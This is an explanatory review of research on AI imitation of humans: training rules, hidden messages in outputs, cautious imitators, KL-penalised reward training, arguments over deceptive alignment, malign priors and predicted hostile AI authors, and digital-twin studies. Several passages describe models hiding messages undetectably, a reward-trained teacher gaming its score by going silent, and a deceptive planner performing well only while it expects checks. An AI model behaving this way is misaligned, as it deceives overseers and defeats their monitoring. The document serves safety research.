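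Taylor's other rule is *retrodiction*. The imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, as in language model pre-training. Hidden messages lower this score even if nobody can detect them. If the imitator puts half its probability on photos with secret messages, it has only half left for the photos the person produces, and its score falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per photo.

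However, the penalty is small if the hidden messages are rare. Reserving 1% of the probability for them adds only 0.01 nats to the penalty per photo. Yudkowsky's dishonest predictors also take advantage of this small penalty.

Retrodiction can also take far more computation than imitation. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of text beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can produce such text easily by choosing two primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. A model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists generally assume is infeasible when the primes are large and random. Taylor and her colleagues describe a related limit on some training methods, which can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, where it is easy to work back from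 the result to the choices that produced it.

A further drawback is that a retrodiction score doesn't show whether the imitator is any good. An imitator that fills 50 empty Sudoku squares at random has a penalty of 50 × ln 9, or about 110 nats. We know this is terrible because the puzzle has only one solution, so a perfect imitator's penalty would be zero. But a penalty of 110 nats on an essay could be excellent or poor, depending on how unpredictable the essay's author is, which nobody knows.

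The block-stacking robot that fails still scores better under both rules, because the usual form of the first rule minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence when the distinguisher is ideal, and retrodiction minimises KL(human‖robot).

### Whether a distinguisher can tell the difference

In 2016, Christiano suggested that a good brain simulation should be hard to tell from the original. This amounts to a test in which one AI builds the simulation and an equally competent AI, the distinguisher, tries to tell it from the brain. Yudkowsky thought it very possible that the whole simulated person would be faithful if a reasonably smart AI couldn't detect any difference in how small columns of neurons behave.

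He also listed ways it could go wrong. The AI might in effect avoid learning about inconvenient differences. Tests on single columns might miss small errors that together gave the simulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia. And an equally smart distinguisher might always be able to tell the simulation from the original, especially if the simulation were fast enough to be worth using, in which case the test couldn't separate good simulations from bad ones.

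Christiano agreed that this last problem was big. He added the opposite problem, that an equally smart distinguisher might be unable to tell a bad simulation from a good one, as with hidden messages.

Which problem arises depends on how the copy differs from the original. The distinguisher wins easily if the copy leaves a visible mark, even a harmless one like the robot's extra seven seconds, and long, detailed outputs give it more chances to find one. It loses if the difference is rare, or if finding it takes a secret key or more computation than it has. Both problems can occur at once. If an imitator draws slightly odd whiskers and also hides messages in its photos, training against a distinguisher will correct the whiskers but won't remove the messages.

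Christiano pointed out that a copy is not always detectable. If the output is a single bit, such as yes or no, it can't contain a harmless quirk that reveals the copy. If a doctor says yes to 70% of similar cases, a copy only needs to say yes with probability 0.7 to avoid detection.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) starts from a 2009 theorem about imitating functions that give a one-bit answer to each question. However complicated the function is, some simulator fools every distinguisher (a circuit that tries to tell the two apart) up to a given size, measured in logic gates. For a fixed error tolerance, the simulator is larger than those distinguishers by at most a constant factor.

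Dwork and Tankala show that a simulator can fool distinguishers much larger than itself, such as those whose size is the hundredth power of its own, if its size limit is allowed to depend on the function. Earlier arguments had suggested that a simulator always has to be larger than the distinguishers it fools. The upper limit on the size of this "supersimulator" is astronomical, so the result shows only what is possible in principle.

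A simulator can also fool a distinguisher while giving wrong answers. Suppose half of a doctor's yes-or-no answers are yes, but which ones depends on a calculation too long for the distinguisher to follow. A simulator that tosses a coin could fool the distinguisher while getting about half the answers wrong. Limiting answers to one bit therefore keeps the distinguisher from always winning, but doesn't ensure that it catches a bad copy.

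Longer answers are harder to simulate. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) proves a similar theorem for answers of several bits, but the size of its simulator grows exponentially with the number of bits, and even a short sentence contains dozens.

Cao and Vempala's main result concerns longer text and connects the two training rules. Suppose a distinguisher looks at k consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin a. Developers could then make the flagged passages slightly less likely, which would reduce KL(real‖model) by at least a²n/4k for documents of n tokens. If a slightly larger model can't achieve a noticeably lower prediction penalty, then no such distinguisher of limited size exists. Training by retrodiction can therefore give the protection of the distinguisher rule without anyone having to build a distinguisher.

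The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which process text in order and keep a working memory. It assumes that training finds the lowest penalty possible for a network of a given size, which real training may not do. The network's running time can grow exponentially with k, so the theorem doesn't contradict the factoring example. The margin is an average over documents like those in the training data, so a model could stay within it and still fail badly in rare or unfamiliar cases.

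Imitation works less well when developers must choose from a fixed set of models and none matches the person. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), the error from next-token prediction, compared with the best model in the set, can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. The paper finds that an efficient method is unlikely to do much better in the worst case.

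### Asking the person when the models disagree

An imitator could also avoid acting where its data don't show what the person would do. Taylor and colleagues describe an early version called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, answers only when they all give the same answer, and otherwise asks a human. Suppose that in its training photos all the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and all the American tanks are under cloud. The data fit both "classify by type of tank" and "classify by brightness". When the learner is shown an American tank in sunshine, the two hypotheses give different answers, so it asks.

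Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this approach to imitating a person in an environment that never resets. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the learner could start again from the beginning, which a sales representative who has offended a client cannot do.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a prior weight. Whenever the person acts, it raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the action well. It then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives that action, and asks the person with the remaining probability.

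Suppose an imitator is left with two candidate models of a doctor. One gives "wait" a probability of 0.7 and "induce labour" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it says "wait" with probability 0.7 and "induce labour" with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the doctor. If the correct model of the doctor is among the candidates kept, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the doctor would, and it never chooses one that the doctor would never take.

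The researchers proved several guarantees. Let w be the prior weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions.

- The true model stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over all time, the expected total is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³. The total is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely.
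- As long as the true model stays among the kept candidates, events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

These guarantees can be very weak in practice, and only the one about things the person would *never* do has much force. For example, with two actions, a prior weight of 1/1,000 for the true model, and α = 1/100,000, the true model survives with probability 99%. The limit on the total is then about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask every time for longer than anyone could wait. The guarantee about unlikely events is weaker still. Over 1,000 decisions, it gives no information unless the event's probability with the person acting is below about 1 in 10 to the power of 158 million.

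Actual performance can be much better than the worst case. In one simulation, a travel agency employee chose four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, which included about 12,300 requests, it asked the employee about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But this was an easy test, because the employee's true model was one of the candidates by design.

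The theorems depend on the same assumption. If the true model is missing, all the plausible candidates may predict something the person would never do, and the imitator will do it without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hoped that a close approximation would be enough, but did not prove it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also treats the assumption as impractical and studies imitation without it. The method also requires someone to choose α without knowing w and the person to remain available, and its full version takes far too much computation to run.

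Asking the human doesn't solve the block-stacking problem either. The robot can predict exactly what the human would do and still be unable to do it. In that case its models all make the same prediction, so it has nothing to ask.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a cheaper relative of this method that works with several existing models. It also addresses hidden messages. Suppose there are three models and developers trust at least two, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then looks up the probability that each model gives this output, and accepts the output with probability

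(average of the two lowest probabilities) / (average of all three)

The method gives no answer if it accepts nothing after R attempts. It almost never accepts an output that only one model would produce. For any set of harmful outputs, the risk of producing one is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models, and nobody has to define the harmful outputs in advance.

In the experiment, two sources produced ordinary images from a text description, while the third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would produce an image with the hidden number a third of the time. The algorithm produced no such images in 30 trials. With one attempt it gave no answer in 37% of trials, and with four attempts it always answered. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the third assigned all its probability to a single image each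 time.

Models from different developers may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, in which case the algorithm will hardly ever answer. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, because two models that agree on the answer produce exactly the same output. The models must also be safe for independent reasons, because if every model imitating a doctor has learned to be too agreeable, they will all give a high probability to overly agreeable replies.

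Other researchers have applied similar caution outside imitation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that can ask a mentor for help in settings where mistakes are permanent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that could reject an action that is dangerous under even some plausible interpretations of its safety rules.

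### Maximising reward while staying close to an imitator

Developers often want a system that does better than the person, so they train it to maximise a reward but add a penalty for moving too far from an imitator. They commonly train language models this way, with the base model as the imitator and KL(system‖imitator) as the penalty. They hope the system will gain some ability without doing anything wildly inhuman.

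*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the imitator. The system should multiply the imitator's probability for each output by the exponential of that output's reward, then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose the imitator gives a strange reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, and its reward is 10 units higher than every other reply's. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the system gives the strange reply 96% of the time. A high enough reward can make any reply likely unless the imitator gives it zero probability.

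An imitator's small errors matter when another system is kept close to the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can be close to an imitator that is itself close to a trusted person, and still be infinitely far from the person, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug, but the imitator prescribes it in 0.5% of cases. KL(doctor‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A system that copies the imitator perfectly gets no penalty, but KL(system‖doctor) is infinite because the system sometimes prescribes the drug.

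The researchers argue that more training data can't teach the imitator to rule out everything the person would never do, at least for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the doctor, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the millionth patient, and from then on does whatever maximises the reward. Both programs fit the existing data equally well. If the second program is only D bits longer, it has at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the first.

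The imitator must therefore give some probability to the doctor changing completely after the millionth patient. A system that maximises reward can wait for that patient and then switch, for a total penalty of at most about D bits. D is small if the event and the reward are easy to describe, and it doesn't grow with the length of the switched behaviour. More data rules out events that have already happened as triggers, but the supply of simple events that haven't happened yet runs out extraordinarily slowly.

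Limiting the total variation distance would be worse than using a KL penalty. Even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the person, a limit of 0.01 lets the system move up to 1% of its probability from ordinary actions to whatever gets the most reward, including a catastrophe. A finite KL penalty at least rules out anything the imitator gives zero probability.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023 that is much weaker than current ones. They trained one copy of the base model to play a teacher in a written conversation, while another copy played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score determined the teacher's reward. The researchers limited the KL divergence between the trained teacher and the base model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

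With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came at the start. After a few silent turns, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little penalty. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it was moderately successful at moving towards silence. Another language model compared the transcripts and chose the untrained teacher's over the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of cases, and over the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

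A limit of 10 nats roughly means that the teacher can settle on behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student wrote, for example, "I didn't want to bother you." If they were right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations, silent turns were about as common as in shorter ones with the 10-nat limit, and more common with the 20-nat limit. The average penalty per word can therefore be small even when behaviour has changed completely.

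The experiment supports the claim that an imitator allows simple, inhuman behaviour and that reward training produces it. The theorem also requires that the best way to get reward is usually simple. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a cautious one that asks for help. If the true model of the person is among the candidate models it has kept, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any system within a given KL limit of the cautious imitator is then within the same limit of the real person. The system may sometimes find no acceptable action and have to stop or ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator. The researchers suggest a collection of separately trained models might be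 a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, because the collection might miss an important possibility.

The proposal would also remove some useful behaviour, such as slow stacking by the block-stacking robot. Suppose an ordinary imitator gives slow stacking a probability of 0.1% because it can't rule it out. A reward for stacked blocks could raise this to 95%, a change of about 6.5 nats, which is well within the silent teacher's limit. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly, as everyone wanted. The cautious imitator would give slow stacking a probability of zero, since the human never does it. The robot would have to ask for help every time, unless someone had already decided that slow stacking counts as the same action as the human's.

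## How an accurate predictor of humans might still be unsafe

Some researchers think an imitator that predicts a person accurately could still be dangerous, because some part of it might pursue an inner goal. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely. Their first argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, whereas training makes an imitator harder to tell from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects a catastrophe should be able to defend every step that would lead to it.

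In an EA Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter objected that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to. This doesn't show that people would refuse that power if they could have it. The commenter still expected imitators to be safe, but only because they would be too weak to take over. Another commenter pointed out that some people want human extinction. That matters less if the designers choose a trustworthy person to copy. The first objection is harder to answer, because amplification could give copies of that person far more power than any human has had.

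In the rest of the paper, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction. They restate each argument as a series of steps and look for the weakest step.

### A planner without human limits

People plan, so a good imitator of people has to learn something like planning. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that it probably won't learn exactly the human kind. If a person plans a few years ahead, for example, the imitator might learn a version with no time limit. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the argument goes:

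1. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would".
2. Some recorded human actions will fit the simpler rule, so an imitator that prefers simple explanations will adopt it for those situations.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue the goal as well as possible.
4. The surest way to achieve a goal is usually to take control of humanity and its resources.

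Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. An imitator has to explain all of its data at once, and "this doctor acts like a human, except in three kinds of case where the doctor plans perfectly" is a more complicated explanation than "this doctor acts like a human". The perfect planner in the fourth step also takes over the world to be sure of succeeding, which nobody in the data has ever done. Even a person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner.

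Krueger met a similar reply in an online discussion and thought it very good, but was unsure how decisive it was. He imagined a neural network that learns through sudden insights. It might discover general planning before it learns human limits and shortcuts, and be dangerous in between. In ordinary imitation training, nobody acts on the predictions of a half-trained system, and records of real people would tend to correct it. But that correction might never happen in situations the records hardly cover. Krueger also acknowledged that an imitator's mistakes might be harmless, or that developers could choose a type of model that can't learn to plan in this way.

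### The part that directs attention

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) criticises the idea that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky argued that it would need them to decide how to think. For an imitator, the argument runs:

1. To imitate a person, a system has to predict what the person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
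3. The part of the system that makes these decisions must have a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources.
5. This part of the system will realise that and seek control.

Cohen and Hutter point out that control is most useful for long-term goals, whereas a single prediction is soon over. Their main reply is about what the attention-directing part would believe. Suppose it has to choose between considering a patient's age first and considering the doctor's workload first. To compare the options, it needs a model of what each choice would do. Cohen and Hutter describe two such models:

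- In Model N, the choice affects only the computation, and nothing matters once the prediction comes out.
- In Model M, the choice also affects Earth, because the computation runs on a physical computer there.

Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't affect the outside world before it produces an output. Some unusual calculation might make the hardware leak a signal, but until this first happens, no evidence favors Model M over Model N. The simpler model should therefore be preferred, which Cohen and Hutter argue is Model N. If the attention-directing part believes Model N, it has no reason to seek control of Earth, because under that model its choices don't affect anything there.

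Model M needs an additional rule that turns each possible choice into a different state of one particular machine, while Model N only has to change a variable in a small calculation. The imitator already has a lot of information about Earth, where its own computer is located, because it has to predict people. Cohen and Hutter argue that this information covers only what the computer actually does, and that a planner also has to predict what would happen if it chose differently.

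This is a good reason to think Model M is more complicated, but it doesn't establish by how much. The additional rule might be short for a system that already understands computers well. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn of a related danger. A predictor has to manage its own computing resources, and it might start to treat the rest of the world as one more resource. They hope that the safe boundary is also the more natural one for a system to learn, but they don't assume it. They also worry that a predictor might search for a program to help with a hard problem, then find and run a harmful one. Unlike a well-meaning agent, a pure predictor would have no reason to try to avoid this.

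### Beings who broadcast the data

The strangest of the six arguments, from a 2016 blog post by Christiano, concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones.

1. Some short programs describe whole universes. As Mark Xu notes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, very simple rules can produce rich results, and intelligent beings may appear in some of these universes.
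2. The beings might work out that predictors elsewhere use programs like theirs to make important decisions.
3. They could then broadcast data from their universe in the hope of matching what some predictor has observed, such as the records of a doctor on Earth.
4. If they match it, the predictor will take their program seriously as an explanation of the records.
5. At a well-chosen moment, they could broadcast a "mistake" that leads the predictor's users to build an AI that serves the beings.

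Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would need a lot of luck, because they would have to pick this doctor's records out of everything they might broadcast. Suppose they choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. The predictor could then use a shorter explanation that leaves out the beings and their mistakes, and simply says that the data come from a random world of this kind. If the beings add even 20 bits to the program, the explanation with the beings starts with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings really were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives too.

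Christiano defended the argument in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* in 2021. He imagined humanity's distant descendants as the broadcasters. They might discover that a very short program generates their physics, suspect that they exist only inside someone's predictor, and use a tiny part of their resources to influence it. If there were only a 1% chance that they would decide to try, this would add only about 7 bits to the length of the explanation.

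Much of the disagreement is about where the predictor reads its data. A program that describes a universe must also specify which part of it to output, and an ordinary camera on Earth is hard to single out. Christiano thought that enormous signals, built deliberately by beings in that universe, would be easier to single out. Cohen objected that the beings couldn't know which features of their universe the predictor reads, so their intelligence wouldn't help them. Christiano answered that they could control many features at once and ignore the rest. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can write these programs down and compare their lengths.

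A different objection, from *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no computer can run the ideal predictor, so the beings would have to influence a practical version of it. A practical predictor would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates galaxies before it reaches the doctor's records is very slow. One commenter replied that the beings wouldn't need to simulate the whole predictor, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government.

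According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build. Hubinger and colleagues think the danger depends on how a model represents the source of its data. If it allows for every conceivable source, it might infer that its data come from a simulation whose operators could change what happens next. It would not infer this if it assumed a particular physical process, such as the collection of text from certain websites.

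### Good predictions as a strategy

The best-known argument about inner goals comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the problem *deceptive alignment*, in which a system knows enough about its training task to seem better suited to it than it is. For an imitator, the steps are:

1. Developers train a neural network to predict recorded human actions.
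2. A network could do well by working out what the person would do and reporting it.
3. Another network could contain a planner with an inner goal, which knows that it is in training and that bad predictions would change it.
4. The planner makes good predictions during training so that its goal survives.
5. Once people rely on the network, the planner pursues its own goal.

Both networks would get the same score in training. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claimed only that this might happen, and that its examples involve systems trained by reward rather than imitation. They also give two reasons to doubt the scenario.

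One is that the planner doesn't need the beliefs in the third step. It exists only because it helps with predictions, and each prediction is a separate calculation. It could do its job while believing that its world ends when the calculation ends, and so have no future to plan for.

The other reason is that the planner couldn't protect itself. Some part of the network must work out what the human would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve the result, which Cohen and Hutter point out requires no intelligence. Training changes the network to improve its predictions, so it should gradually turn the planner's part of the network to better use. They compare this with a network that has learned to identify both pictures and music, then loses its ability with music as its developers continue to train it only on pictures. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive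 and depends on how the network is built, particularly on whether the planner shares its internal numbers with the part that predicts the human.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) also consider prediction a comparatively safe training task, but for a different reason. They argue that training is more likely to produce a deceptive system when the intended goal is hard to describe, because the network can more easily learn a simple goal of its own and work out what its trainers want as it goes along. Satisfying human preferences is very hard to describe, but predicting the next word is easy to describe for a system that already understands the world.

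They are less confident than Cohen and Hutter about the rest. Understanding its own situation can help a model predict some texts, such as papers about machine learning, so training somewhat favors the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter consider unnecessary. A model that predicts people must also represent long-term planning, because people plan. Later training for reward could lead the model to use this ability to pursue a goal of its own.

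That last possibility limits the scope of Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. They say the risk from imitators stands in stark contrast to the risk from AI trained to achieve long-term goals. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as trained for reward while being kept close to a predictor. Even if every reply to the six arguments succeeds, the replies would not show that those models are safe.

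### Simulated reasoning and stories about AI

Cohen and Hutter spend less time on the remaining two arguments. In 2023, Yudkowsky pointed out that a system that can simulate a person's reasoning about how to achieve a goal must itself be able to reason that way. The worry is that the system might start using this ability to pursue goals in the real world. Cohen and Hutter answer that such reasoning only produces a plan. A simulated businessperson might work out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. If developers connect the imitator to an email account, the plan it carries out should still be one a human would make.

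In a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligence, and then acts as that superintelligence would. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has little reason to believe this unless someone prompts it with such a story. Even then, they argue, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the real world.

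This reply assumes that the author is human. A model that has also read text by AI systems may predict an AI author instead.

### When the predicted author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that has no inner goal and simply predicts text well. They gave the heading "The future of AI" to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which wrote a short article. When they then had it complete a sentence about who wrote the article, it answered "an AI writer". When the same sentence came straight after the heading, it gave the name Sophia. Its later training as an assistant may have influenced the first answer, but its training data also included plenty of articles by AI.

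The problem gets worse when users ask for something exceptional. In 1990, an extraordinarily strong game of chess was most likely played by great human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a user who wants excellent research might ask a model to predict a paper from ten years in the future that solves a famous problem. The model then has to predict the most likely author of such a paper, which may be an AI.

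Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to humans producing the requested paper, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to the existence of a hostile superintelligence that would certainly produce it to mislead readers. The hostile AI is then about ten times as likely as humans to be the author, so the model should give it a probability of about 91%. If the chance of human success is only 1 in a million, this rises to 99.9%. The model could be dangerous without being superintelligent or having seen text by a superintelligence. Even a mediocre guess at what a hostile AI would write could be harmful, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to act like one.

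If humans did not produce all of the data, a predictor can fail to imitate humans because it predicts the data accurately. Cohen and Hutter's short argument doesn't cover this case, because an imitator that is indistinguishable from its data is indistinguishable from humans only if humans produced the data. A system trained only on one doctor's records avoids the problem, but Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a pure imitator to do better than the people it copies. They are interested in general predictors because these might predict what people more capable than any in the data would do.

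They discuss several remedies and find problems with all of them. A user could describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war after which enough AI safety researchers survive to continue their work for a long time. Such a description makes a future AI author less likely, but it can't rule out a hostile AI that already exists and has faked the evidence. If the described world is less likely than such a deception, the description does more harm than good.

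Developers could train the model only on old data, from when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but the model would then lack information about later discoveries. They could also remove all AI-written text from the data, so that the model learns to predict only human writing. However, any AI-written text that slipped through would weaken this training, and a hostile AI could still get its text into the data by persuading humans to write it.

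Another remedy is to split a large request into many small ones, each of which a human could plausibly answer. But users can't feed the answers back in and build on them, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. This rules out most forms of amplification. Each request also adds a chance of receiving text written by a hostile AI.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for less, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest a limit of what a group of highly capable people could do in perfect conditions over perhaps five years. They also advise users never to ask for more than the model can deliver, because doing so makes the model more likely to predict text by an AI author without improving the answer.

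Critics have doubted that the approach is practical, because users need to know which situation a prompt leads the model to simulate, and this is hard to find out. If users just try prompts until the answers look good, they are selecting for answers that please them, much as reward training does. One critic also argued that people would have to wait for a larger model to match what a smaller one could do with ordinary training, and that the larger model would be more dangerous. A supporter accepted most of these points for the models of the time, but expected developers to build the larger models anyway and wanted people to understand the risks in advance.

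A prediction can also change what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a fall in share prices, which leads its users to sell and makes prices fall. Similarly, if a model simulating a doctor drafts a recommendation to induce labour and the busy doctor approves it, the prediction has come true, even though the doctor might have recommended waiting without the draft. One remedy is to have the model predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

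### What tests of outputs can reveal

Testers could detect Krueger's planner, which lacks human limits, by comparing its answers with a person's. It would plan too thoroughly or too far ahead, at least if the tests included situations where a real person would cut corners.

The other inner goals are much harder to detect this way. If an attention-directing part believes Model M, it makes the same predictions as one that believes Model N until it finds a way to act on its belief. The broadcasting beings match the data perfectly until they choose not to. A deceptive planner gives good answers as long as it thinks a bad one would be noticed. Hubinger and colleagues put little trust in occasional checks against such a planner, because it might recognise them or gamble that nobody will check a particular answer, and a single answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a prediction is about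 what a person would do in a situation that never arises, there is no real answer to check it against.

Whether a test can reveal an AI author depends on what the model is asked to write. If the doctor could write the text today, testers can ask the doctor to write it and compare that version with the model's. They can also ask the model who the author is, as the researchers did with GPT-3.5. Neither method helps much with a brilliant paper from the future. There is no human version to compare, and a hostile AI trying to mislead readers would make its paper seem human, so an accurate prediction of that paper would seem human too.

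A test can favour a system that influences the person it is meant to predict. Suppose a model drafts a doctor's answers, and testers count how often the doctor ends up agreeing with it. A model whose drafts sway the doctor will score better than one that predicts what the doctor would have decided alone. Testers can avoid this by recording the doctor's answer before showing the draft.

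## Studies that compare people with simulations of themselves

Researchers build a digital twin from a large amount of information about a person, then put new questions to both. They record the person's answers before anyone sees the twin's predictions, then compare the two answers to each question. This shows directly where the twin goes wrong, as long as the person is available to answer.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset made for this purpose. The researchers paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences, including classic experiments on biases in judgement. Each participant spent about two and a half hours on the questions, over four sessions in early 2025. The last session repeated 88 of the questions, and people's new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of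 about 82%. Digital twins that hadn't seen the answers to those questions scored about 72%, or 88% of the people's own score. How impressive this is depends on how well a twin could score without knowing anything about the person.

### Two ways to score a twin

Researchers calculate individual-level accuracy by dividing the average gap between people's answers and their twins' answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. Suppose five people answer 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and every twin says 5. The twins are off by 0.6 points on average and the largest possible gap is 6, so their accuracy is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.90. Yet the twins' answers reflect only roughly what people say in general and contain no information about any of the five individuals.

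Between-person correlation measures, one question at a time, whether the people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the people's, and 0 if there is no relation. If every twin answers 5, their answers don't distinguish between people, and the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the twins' answers. Some researchers count it as zero, and others leave such questions out. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) dropped 8 of its 20 rating questions from a similar measure because all the people or all the twins had given the same rating. Dropping a question because all the twins gave the same rating hides one of their worst failures.

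A high correlation isn't enough either. If the five twins answer 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every answer is two points too low and accuracy falls to 0.67. A patient could use these twins to learn which of two doctors is more cautious, but not how cautious either doctor is.

Researchers sometimes compute a different correlation, across many questions for one person at a time. A high score is much easier to get this way. Nearly everyone agrees that hospitals should be clean, and few people say they enjoy waiting rooms, so a twin that gives the average answer to both questions will match almost anybody's pattern of answers.

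### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far. It was first a preprint and later appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered the studies, the outcomes and the basic scoring in advance. Each twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, prompted with its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

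| Information about the person | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random guesses, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random guesses already score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Most of the improvement over guessing comes from the model's general idea of how people answer. Hundreds of personal answers added only 0.002 to what 14 demographic facts achieved, a difference that could easily be chance. They helped more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 is still weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence. (The correlation without personal data is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

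Correlation and accuracy can diverge widely, as they did for how much people felt a lack of control. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Peng and colleagues tried to improve the twins by using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. The best correlation they got was 0.232, from the original model with its randomness turned off. They also trained a conventional prediction program separately for each outcome, using the same records plus other participants' answers to the question. Even with 650 of those answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had none of them, but did as well as the program did with about 180. So part of the problem is that 500 answers about personality, reasoning and money are of limited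 help in predicting whether someone will share a news article.

The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions.

One is *insufficient individuation*, meaning twins stay too close to the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale converted to 0–1, twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from those of their own person, but only 0.175 away from those the model gave with no personal data.

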